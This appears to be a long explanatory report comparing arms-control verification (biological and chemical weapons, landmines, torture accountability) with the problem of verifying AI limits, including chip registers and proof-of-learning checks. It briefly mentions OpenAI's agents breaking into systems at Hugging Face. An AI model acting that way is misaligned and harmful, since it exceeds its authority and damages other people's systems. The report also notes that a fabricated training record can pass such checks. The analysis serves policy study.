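In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he objected mainly that the draft copied the chemical treaty. The chemicals needed to make a nerve agent have civilian uses, but only a limited number of plants can make them economically, and those plants need recognisable equipment because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological laboratory could switch to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed too often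 for any list to stay accurate.

Suppose that a country has 10,000 such facilities, declares 500 and receives 50 visits a year. If one of the 10,000 is a secret weapons laboratory and both selections are random, the chance that inspectors visit it in a given year is

(500 ÷ 10,000) × (50 ÷ 500) = 0.5%

The figures are invented, and they overstate the inspectors' chances of success, because a government is less likely to declare a weapons laboratory than any other.

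Mahley had several further objections:

- Most visits would take place in countries with large biological industries, which were the least likely to be making weapons.
- Inspectors could learn trade secrets from ordinary details such as a plant's capacity or layout, and a rival could make false accusations that were expensive to refute.
- Declarations could expose American defences against germ weapons. Exempting such work from declaration would give cheats somewhere to hide.
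- Some governments wanted other states to give up their export controls on biological technology in return, and some wanted to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks.
- The draft did not meet American conditions for ratification, so the United States would probably not have joined.

More than fifty of the roughly fifty-five states in the talks had just supported the draft as a basis for agreement. Supporters wanted to combine declarations and random visits with investigations of specific suspicions, so that a cheating government would be less confident of escaping detection. They did not expect the random visits to find a hidden laboratory.

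Mahley's argument about numbers is strong against random visits but much weaker against investigations that follow a tip. After Pasechnik defected, the British and American governments had a good idea where to look but no right to go there at short notice. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced reliable information. The 1991 tour gives him some support, since the experts saw the right buildings and still could not make the Soviet government admit anything.

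The talks collapsed that summer, as Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Even without the U.S. rejection, the talks might have failed over export controls. Members have continued to discuss how to strengthen the treaty, but it still has no inspectors.

### How chemical inspections work

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the chemical treaty's inspections. A state that joins goes through the first three of these steps, and any member can request the fourth:

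1. **Declaration.** Within thirty days the state lists its chemical weapons, with their quantities and locations, and the plants that made them. Every year it also declares civilian plants that make or use certain listed chemicals above set amounts.
2. **Inspection.** OPCW inspectors visit the declared stores, compare the weapons with the list and make sure that nobody removes any. They also make routine visits to some of the civilian plants.
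3. **Supervised destruction.** The state destroys the weapons at its own expense, usually by burning the chemicals or neutralising them with other chemicals. It may not bury them or dump them at sea. Inspectors stay at the plant while it operates and record what goes in.
4. **Challenge inspection.** A member that suspects another can demand an inspection of any site in that country, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, though it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours.

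The United States destroyed the last declared chemical weapon, one of its own munitions, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of chemical weapons (OPCW, 2023). The United States finished eleven years after the treaty's final extended deadline and received no penalty. Other members tolerated the delay, probably because inspectors could confirm that the work was continuing.

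The figure covers only what states declared. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Six months later, someone used Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin, to poison a former Russian spy in England. Britain blames the Russian state, which denies responsibility. A few grams of nerve agent can kill many people, so the features that make an arsenal easy to inspect do little to help inspectors find a small secret supply.

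The treaty provides for challenge inspections to find hidden weapons, but no member is known to have ever requested one. A member that requested one might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused member would claim to be innocent.

Governments can still punish individuals without a finding by the OPCW. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories in July 2026. It says they helped develop Novichok and a chemical believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. Such sanctions usually freeze assets and bar travel. They let governments name the people responsible much sooner than they could through a trial, but the accused have far less opportunity to answer the evidence.

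### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to avoid American air strikes. A few weeks earlier, a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, had killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by some counts. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 26 sites. In 2014 foreign ships took the chemicals out of the country, and the OPCW later confirmed that the chemicals had been destroyed.

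The declaration was false, and attacks continued. Many involved chlorine, which is legal to own because industry and waterworks need it. Assad's government denied using chemical weapons.

At first the OPCW could establish only whether an attack had taken place, while a joint team with the United Nations identified the attackers. Russia, Assad's ally, ended that team's work in 2017 with its Security Council veto. The next year the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto, voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself. According to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*, OPCW investigators had named those responsible for seven attacks by January 2026, in most cases Syrian forces. The chemical treaty thus had investigators whose work Russia could not block, which the biological treaty lacks.

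The penalty was mild. In April 2021, OPCW members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organization. Assad had kept forbidden weapons through years of civil war, and losing those rights was unlikely to make him give them up. He stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

Syria's new government let inspectors into places that Assad's government had kept closed. The OPCW had reason to suspect about 100 additional sites, AP (2026) reported, and in May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 aerial bombs like those used in a 2017 attack and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used at Ghouta, according to *بعثة سوريا لدى منظمة الحظر*, a report by the Syrian state news agency SANA. Searchers also found ingredients for sarin.

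In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, all unfilled, its first confirmed destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014. But 19 of the 26 problems the OPCW had identified in Syria's declaration were still open, and some may involve large quantities of chemicals. In November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said a team had just identified more equipment probably connected with chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

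Under Assad, inspectors could tell that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could not find everything missing from it without the government's help. The new government says it has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

The change of government also made arrests possible. SANA reported that 18 people connected with the programme, including senior officers and former scientists, were in detention and under investigation. No court is known to have convicted anyone over the attacks so far. France's highest court annulled an arrest warrant for Assad in July 2025 because he had been head of state when judges issued it. French judges reportedly issued a new one days later, but Assad lives in Russia, which shows no sign of handing him over.

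### Leaving the mine treaty lawfully

Assad joined a treaty and broke it in secret. Five European states recently announced instead that they were leaving the Ottawa treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines. They waited until its obligations no longer bound them before they began planning to acquire mines.

To leave, a member must explain its reasons and give six months' notice. If it is fighting a war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left at the end of 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

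All five were worried about Russia, which never joined the treaty. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a senior member of the Polish parliament's defence commission, argued that mines would appear on Polish soil in any conflict, and that the only question was whether they would all be Russian. She also said Ukraine had slowed the 2022 invasion with almost three million anti-personnel mines, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. If this is true, Ukraine broke the treaty, because it was a member at the time.

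Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the country would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours of a threat, and officials plan to resume producing mines. Finland plans to acquire one million mines. In *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, Overton (2026) criticises this as a danger to civilians. None of the five faced a penalty under the treaty, because they had followed its exit procedure.

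Ukraine could not do the same because it was at war. It says it has "suspended" the treaty until the war ends, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). If the critics are right, Ukraine would breach the treaty by making the same mines that Poland can now make lawfully.

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals cannot explain that figure, because the first took effect only in the last days of the year. They may add to casualties in later years if the five states lay mines.

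The notice period gave other governments and campaigners six months to argue with the departing states while the ban still applied to them. Critics of Anthropic had no such chance in February 2026, because the company published its weaker safety policy on the day it took effect. But an exit clause does little to stop a government that prefers to cheat. The Soviet Union could have left the biological treaty by giving three months' notice and a written explanation to the Security Council. Instead, it stayed in the treaty and kept its weapons programme, which avoided alerting the countries it might have used the weapons against.

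### Why an AI model is harder to inspect

The OPCW could verify the destruction of chemical weapons partly because an arsenal is bulky, needs particular raw materials and is made in recognisable factories. Biological weapons share these features much less, and a trained AI model has almost none of them.

| Feature | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | A trained AI model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
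| Bulk | Stockpiles can weigh thousands of tonnes | A small culture can regrow a large stock | The weights fit on a few disks |
| Raw materials | Treaty members must declare plants that handle certain chemicals | Many ordinary laboratories use the same germs and nutrients | Copying the weights uses up no material |
| Production plant | Toxic and corrosive chemicals require special equipment | A vaccine factory has similar equipment | Training needs a large data centre, but copying does not |

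Training is the partial exception, because it takes thousands of specialised chips that inspectors might be able to count. After training, closing the data centre does not remove copies of the model stored elsewhere. Inspectors who watch a nerve agent burn can subtract it from the declared stock, but they have no equivalent total for copies of a model.

These physical features did less to expose the worst breaches. Outsiders learned most of what they did about the Soviet programme from an accident and two defectors, and about the Syrian one from attacks on people and, later, a change of government. Similar events can expose a broken promise about AI. Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and an employee can report a secret model as Pasechnik reported a secret laboratory. This history therefore gives more reason to doubt that inspectors could confirm a model's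 retirement than to doubt that anyone would ever discover a breach.

Civilian uses make both biology and AI harder to regulate. A vaccine laboratory may need live anthrax bacteria, so the biological convention bans germs only in types and quantities that lack a peaceful justification. Biopreparat could use its civilian status as cover for the same reason. Anthropic's Mythos Preview presents a similar problem because defenders and attackers both want a model that finds security flaws.

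Quantity can reveal a biological weapons program, since no vaccine maker needs tons of weapons-grade anthrax. But an AI developer needs only one copy of a model for either lawful or forbidden use. To tell which use is occurring, an inspector would have to see who is using the model and what they ask it to do, which Anthropic apparently could not see when the Pentagon was using Claude.

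## Governments' limits on their own and each other's AI

Governments also promise to limit their own use of AI. Since 2024, US federal agencies have been under orders to stop using high-risk AI that lacks minimum safeguards. The United States and China have made two much vaguer promises to each other, one in 2024 about nuclear weapons and one in 2026 about AI incidents. They have not agreed to limit the training of AI models, and if they did, neither could yet be confident that the other was complying.

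### The order to switch off unsafe systems

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, gave them until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affects people's rights or safety, or else stop using it. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, issued the order in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum known by its number, M-24-10.

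President Trump's budget director replaced the Biden administration's memo M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memo still requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacks the required safeguards, but sets a new deadline of April 2026. The requirement covers uses such as identifying suspects by their faces, diagnosing patients and deciding who keeps a benefit.

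| Subject | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards | Nine for every covered system, and six more if it affects rights | Seven for every "high-impact" system |
| Extensions | OMB can grant up to one year | No provision |
| Waivers | The agency's chief AI officer can grant them | The same |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration |
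| Deciding that a listed use is not high-risk after all | The chief AI officer decides and reports to OMB within 30 days | An agency official notifies the chief AI officer, and OMB can ask for the document |

Under both memoranda, agencies must test a system, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. Vought dropped the duties to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them and to offer a human alternative where feasible. Neither memorandum covers national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not apply the safeguards to any of their systems.

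An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard only after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. Most agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

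The agency itself decides whether to switch a system off. OMB can demand its records, but neither memorandum provides for OMB to order a shutdown or sets a penalty for ignoring the deadline. Both also state that they create no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a non-compliant system would have to sue under some other law. Vought's memorandum added some individual responsibility by requiring whoever accepts a system's risks to sign its impact assessment, but it attaches no consequence to signing a bad one.

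### How many systems agencies stopped

Nobody has published how many systems agencies switched off for lacking safeguards. The first deadline probably stopped few systems. By mid-December 2024, agencies had identified 227 uses that affected rights or safety, and OMB had granted extensions for 206 of them, or 91 per cent, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. Many of these systems already had some safeguards. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* reports that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 per cent of the flagged uses.

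The extensions would have expired by December 2025, but Vought cancelled the old memorandum before then. A system that lacked safeguards at the first deadline could therefore keep running for sixteen months without breaking either set of rules.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories. Agencies left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85 per cent of those in operation. Some agencies may have had safeguards they did not describe, and the inventories came out before the April deadline.

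When the federal deadline for AI risk management passed, a reporter asked 28 agencies what they had done, and FedScoop published the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had documented safeguards for 90 systems and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short, but did not say how many systems that was. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

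Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July. The department had retired three high-impact systems and moved a fourth, which analyses number plates, from operation back to a pilot, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Since 2019, one of the retired systems, "Hurricane Score", had rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while officials processed their cases.

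With one system that the State Department retired, these reports identify nine high-impact systems that agencies withdrew or moved back, about 2 per cent of Brookings' 445. The true number may be higher because Labor and others gave no figures. But the agencies seldom explained the changes, so they may have stopped fewer than nine because of missing safeguards.

About 9 per cent of the uses in the 2025 inventories were retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, but projects end for many reasons, so this figure does not show how many were retired because of M-25-21. The Small Business Administration told Congress's audit office that all 21 uses on an internal list had been shut down, paused or never deployed by March 2025, FedScoop reported. The agency had paused its systems to check them against new executive orders, a month before M-25-21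 was issued.

### Relabelling instead of stopping

Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document-search tool that was not classified as high-impact. An agency can avoid the safeguards more easily by deciding that a system is not high-impact. The 2025 inventories list 110 uses in categories that OMB presumed to be high-impact but that agencies decided were not. Brookings also found 32 systems that agencies had classified as risky in 2024 and downgraded in 2025, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement.

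The usual reason was that the system's output was not "a principal basis" for a decision. If software ranks 500 visa applications by suspected fraud and an officer reads only the top 20, the agency can argue that the officer makes every decision and the ranking is not a principal basis for any of them, although the ranking determined which 480 applications nobody examined. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI played any part in the decision. The problem predates Vought, since the older memorandum also used the phrase "principal basis".

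Some downgrades are reasonable. The Energy Department reclassified two general office assistants, which may seldom affect anyone's rights. But Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted what it had published about the tool's safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement did the same when it moved its number-plate tool back to pilot status, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025.

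An agency can have a good reason to keep a non-compliant system. Some of the Veterans Affairs systems help doctors review colonoscopies and breast scans, and switching one off over a missing document could harm patients. Waivers allow for this but require the agency to publish its reasons. Agencies are also supposed to publish their reasons for downgrades, but they have failed to do so without any known penalty. Outsiders noticed only because they could compare old inventories with new ones.

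### Human control of nuclear weapons

Most military AI lies outside these inventories, so promises about it depend largely on what governments choose to disclose. On 16 November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the statement.

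The two leaders affirmed the need for human control, but they did not promise it or define it. An AI system could detect an apparent attack, recommend a response and give an officer ninety seconds to approve it. The officer would still make the decision, but with little chance to question the recommendation.

Neither country can check the other's compliance. An inspector would have to examine the nuclear command system, which either government would be extremely reluctant to show a rival. Even a full inspection might only establish that a person has to press a button, and the government could change the software after the inspector leaves. The statement also doesn't provide for a judge or a penalty.

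Neither country is publicly known to have broken the commitment, but the public probably wouldn't find out if one had. The two governments are also not known to have added a definition or a way to check compliance. The statement may still be useful, because an American or Chinese officer who opposes automating a launch decision can now cite their president's words.

### The 2026 dialogue and incident channel

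In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), American and Chinese officials had discussed the subject shortly before the summit. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry also announced the talks and the channel, but that its only comment on the American name for the technology was that it "respects" it.

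The agreement requires the two governments to talk but does not limit any AI system. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents a government should report, or what it should disclose about them, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the deal. Anyone can check whether a meeting took place. But if China does not report an incident, the United States would have to learn of it some other way, and China could then say that it was too minor to report.

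A government also cannot pass on a warning it never received. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into systems in either country might meet that threshold. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July, and the company says it needed about a week after the attack to identify them. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the US government might have had no explanation to give in the days when China most wanted one.

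The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that on 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue existed and the US and China were setting up the channel. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. By early December, there was no known public record of what the November talks had covered or of anyone using the channel.

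Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could allow. He said talks could still help each side understand the risks and build some confidence. A limit on training would require much more, because each country would have to let the other check what its most valuable computers were doing.

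### What inspectors would look for

Yonadav Shavit set out the first detailed scheme for such checks in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He proposed tracking the specialised chips that training requires and checking what they had computed. Suppose that the United States and China each promise not to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure that California uses to define frontier developers. A common Nvidia chip of 2022, the H100, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. To finish in 90 days, or 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, a developer would need

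10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

Newer chips are faster, so it would need fewer of them.

The two countries would first set up a register of who owns each advanced chip. It helps that only a few factories can make such chips and that manufacturers already give them serial numbers. Buyers would report resales and breakages, and inspectors would visit some owners to check that the chips were there. No international register exists, and nobody has tested whether one would work if a government tried to cheat.

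Smuggling suggests how hard it would be to keep a complete register of chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their central estimate was 140,000, enough for four runs like the one above. A register would also miss chips made in a secret factory and chips that owners hid before the register began.

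**Data-centre inspection.** With cooling and other equipment, 32,000 of these chips use roughly 45 megawatts, about as much as a small city's homes. Satellites can spot a new building with that much cooling equipment, and inspectors could then count the chips inside. Governments have the satellites but no agreed right to enter each other's data centres. Inspectors could see that the chips were running but not what they were running, since a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one from the outside. A developer might also avoid large sites by splitting a run among many small ones. Companies have trained modest models this way, but it is harder for the largest models because the sites must keep exchanging data.

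**Records and re-running.** To find out what the chips had been doing, Shavit proposed these steps:

1. During training, each chip occasionally stores a hash of the model's weights, which does not reveal the weights themselves.
2. The developer keeps a record of the run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors pick some chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask the developer for the records that explain them.
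4. On a computer that both sides trust, they repeat a short stretch of the training and compare the result with the developer's copy.

If the developer's copy is W and the repeated stretch produces W′, the inspectors accept the record when

distance(W, W′) < ε

The tolerance ε is necessary because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so even an honest repetition may not match exactly. But a cheat can exploit the tolerance. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a fabricated record could pass checks of this type. Researchers have since reduced the rounding problem, but nobody has publicly tested the whole procedure on a frontier model whose developer was determined to cheat.

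Sampling works much better here than in a search for one hidden copy of a model, because a large run leaves traces on every chip it uses. If a country has a million registered chips and a forbidden run uses 32,000 of them, inspectors who check 100 chips at random have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one that took part:

1 − (1 − 0.032)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

The calculation assumes that the register is complete and that the chips' records are genuine. China might not trust security features in an American chip, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes adding separate monitoring devices that inspectors could attach to the chips, such as recorders on the network cables. Inspectors could then compare two independent records of the same work. The devices would also have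 to protect the developer's secrets, and many of these technologies do not exist yet.

Even perfect training records would not stop a government from misusing a model it already had. It could, for example, run thousands of copies to attack foreign networks. Inspectors could check users' requests for signs of such attacks, but the requests might include military plans or medical records.

**Interviews and intelligence.** Baker and colleagues also propose methods that rely on people, such as programmes for whistleblowers. Inspectors could interview engineers in private and compare their accounts with the records. Intelligence agencies could watch for unusual chip purchases or researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Arms control has long used such methods, and a defector gave Britain its best early evidence of the Soviet germ-weapons programme. For AI, no treaty gives inspectors a right to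 question staff or protects staff who talk. Interviews might uncover a secret project that used too few chips for the other checks to detect, but they would miss it if its staff were too loyal or frightened to talk.

### Whether verification is ready enough to negotiate

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI by using several largely independent methods, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them, but they say this needs significant research progress first. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near term. They agree that the ideal tools are not ready, but argue that physical access can often make up for this. Inspectors who can stay in a data centre and examine its equipment depend less on tamper-proof chips. In their view, the main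 thing missing is political will, and governments could begin negotiating before engineers finish the tools.

Governments are especially unwilling to give inspectors access to their AI systems. Coe and Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to make the inspected country vulnerable. Their theory concerns weapons in general, but it fits AI closely because an inspector who learned how a developer trained its best model could take that knowledge home. OMB's rules exempt national security systems even from safeguards that American officials would check, so Chinese inspectors are unlikely to get access to those systems.

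Limits on computing power also weaken as training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, after two years a developer could match the 10²⁶-operation model with an eighth of the computing power, or about 4,000 chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips in under two months. This took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate, a thirtieth of the limit, yet V3 rivalled some leading American models at the time. Sara Hooker concluded in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between computing power and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work well.

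Negotiators could respond by setting a much lower limit. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach that limit. The group also proposed restricting research into more efficient methods, which would make even this limit outdated. A limit that low would bring many universities and ordinary companies under inspection, and governments would find banned research harder to detect than a data centre.

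The efficiency objection is strong against a treaty that tries to prevent a particular capability by setting a fixed limit on computing. It is weaker against one that aims to slow down the largest training runs, because the developer with the most chips can also use the better methods and would still be ahead of a cheat with 4,000 chips. The secrecy objection applies to both kinds of treaty, though less to commercial data centres than to military ones.

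Negotiators therefore don't need to wait for perfect verification, but they shouldn't sign a limit that depends on it. The United States and China could use their new dialogue to exchange lists of large civilian data centres and have a joint team test the re-running procedure at one site in each country. If the test failed, neither government would have given up a model for a promise it could not check.

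## Why the torture ban has punished so few people

Inspectors can expose a broken promise, but somebody else has to punish it. The ban on torture is a good test of whether anyone does, because it has no exceptions and a treaty obliges governments to act against suspects. Even so, few torturers go to prison, and the officials who approve their methods are imprisoned even less often.

### What the convention requires

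The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) defines torture as intentionally causing severe physical or mental pain, for a purpose such as obtaining information, with an official's involvement or consent. Neither war nor any other emergency justifies it, and nor does an order from a superior. Each member state must:

- make torture a crime, along with attempts and complicity, and set penalties that reflect its gravity;
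- investigate promptly and impartially whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed torture on its territory;
- extradite a suspect it finds on its territory, or submit the case to its own prosecutors, even if the torture took place abroad.

The duty to prosecute or extradite sometimes works. Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, had lived in Senegal for two decades when the International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that Senegal must put his case to its prosecutors or extradite him. A special court in Senegal sentenced him to life in prison in 2016. But Belgium had to sue Senegal to get the ruling, and few governments will bring such a case for another country's victims.

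The convention also requires prosecutors to decide whether to bring a case as they would for any other serious crime, so they can decline in good faith if the evidence is weak. A committee of ten experts reviews the reports that states submit about themselves. It can open a confidential inquiry into systematic torture, but it needs the state's agreement to visit and cannot punish anyone.

In 2021 the UN's special rapporteur on torture, an independent expert who reports to the General Assembly, concluded that the "vast majority" of those responsible are not held to account. Nobody has a reliable count of torturers, so this is an informed judgment and not a measured rate. Nils Melzer, in *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment* (2021), gave these causes:

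- Governments deny that the torture happened, that they were responsible for it, or that it was wrong.
- They obstruct cases through time limits, immunities and the withholding of evidence, including victims' own medical records.
- Investigations take so long that evidence decays and time limits expire.
- Officials blame a few "bad apples" and leave the policy behind the abuse alone.
- Investigators lack money, training or independence.
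- Victims fear reprisals, and judges mistake the effects of trauma on memory for lying.
- Past torture that went unpunished makes new torture seem tolerable.
- Some laws still allow corporal punishment or discrimination, which exposes people to abuse.

Some governments reward torturers. In *Combating torture*, an International Bar Association panel discussion, the Zimbabwean lawyer Beatrice Mtetwa described suing over torture committed by a man who had since been promoted.

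### The CIA's secret prisons

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) counted at least 119 prisoners. The CIA used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 of them. It kept some awake for up to 180 hours, and its own records describe the waterboarding of one man as "a series of near drownings". At least 26 prisoners did not meet the president's standard for detention.

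The CIA had asked for legal approval before it used the techniques. On 1 August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the government on the law, issued two opinions. It argued in the first that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure, and that necessity might justify methods that broke the law. It approved ten techniques in the second for use on the prisoner Abu Zubaydah. The Senate committee found that the lawyers had relied on inaccurate information from the CIA about the prisoner and the techniques, and had not checked it. The department withdrew the first opinion in 2004.

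The CIA contested much of the Senate Intelligence Committee's study. According to TIME, it disagreed with the committee about 18 of the 20 cases cited as evidence that the programme was ineffective. Its director, John Brennan, said that the interrogations had produced intelligence that saved lives. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) reported that the committee's Republicans agreed with Brennan's earlier description of the study as a "prosecutor's brief". Whether the techniques worked does not affect whether they were legal, because the convention makes no exception for torture that yields results. The study did not assess their legality, but Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, wrote in the foreword that in her personal view the CIA had tortured prisoners. President Barack Obama had said much the same in August 2014.

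In 2009 Obama's attorney general, Eric Holder, asked John Durham, a career prosecutor, to review whether interrogators had broken the law. Holder ruled out prosecuting anyone who had acted in good faith and within the Justice Department's legal guidance (Holder, 2009, *Statement of Attorney General Eric Holder Regarding a Preliminary Review*). Durham looked into the treatment of 101 prisoners, some of whom turned out never to have been in CIA custody, and recommended full criminal investigations of two deaths. In August 2012 the department closed both without charges.

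The official reason was that the admissible evidence would not be enough to convict anyone beyond reasonable doubt. Holder, in *Statement of Attorney General Eric Holder on Closure of Investigation*, added that the inquiry had not settled whether the conduct was proper. Zachary Katznelson, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote in *Torture with Impunity* (2012) that it was disgraceful that not one CIA official would face a federal court over the abuse. Lack of evidence is a good reason to drop a case, but the department did not publish the evidence it had, so outsiders could not judge whether Durham was right.

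The armed forces did only slightly better. Human Rights First's *Holder Decision to Drop CIA Torture Investigation Criticized* (2012) cites the group's earlier study of almost 100 deaths in US military custody, nearly half of which appeared to result from homicide or physical abuse. The authorities punished somebody in 12 of those cases, and the longest sentence for a torture-related death was five months.

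### Two prosecutions that ended in convictions

American courts are known to have convicted only one person working for the CIA of abusing a prisoner in these years. He was David Passaro, a former army medic working as a contractor at an American base in Afghanistan. In June 2003 he interrogated Abdul Wali, an Afghan suspected of organising rocket attacks, who had given himself up at the gate. Over two days Passaro threw him to the ground and beat him with a heavy flashlight, according to Courthouse News. Wali died. Strong local objections prevented an autopsy, which may be why prosecutors charged Passaro with assault and not homicide. A jury convicted him in 2006, and after an appeal he received 80 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Government Contract Employee Re-Sentenced for Assault Charge* (2010).

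Passaro was unusually easy to prosecute because he had done the beating himself, on an army base where soldiers could testify about it. The appeal court also found evidence that he had no authority to assault prisoners, according to Prison Legal News' *Conviction of CIA Contractor Who Fatally Beat Afghan Detainee Upheld on Appeal*. He was guilty and therefore not a scapegoat, but convicting him did not require anyone to examine the policy at the secret prisons.

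Italy convicted far more people. In February 2003 CIA agents seized Hassan Nasr, an Egyptian imam known as Abu Omar, in a Milan street and had him flown to Egypt, where interrogators tortured him. Milan prosecutors identified the agents, partly from mobile-phone records. In November 2009 a Milan court convicted 22 CIA agents and an American military officer in their absence, and Italy's highest court upheld the verdicts in 2012, the German broadcaster DW reported. Three more convictions followed, bringing the total to the 26 Americans counted by the American Society of International Law.

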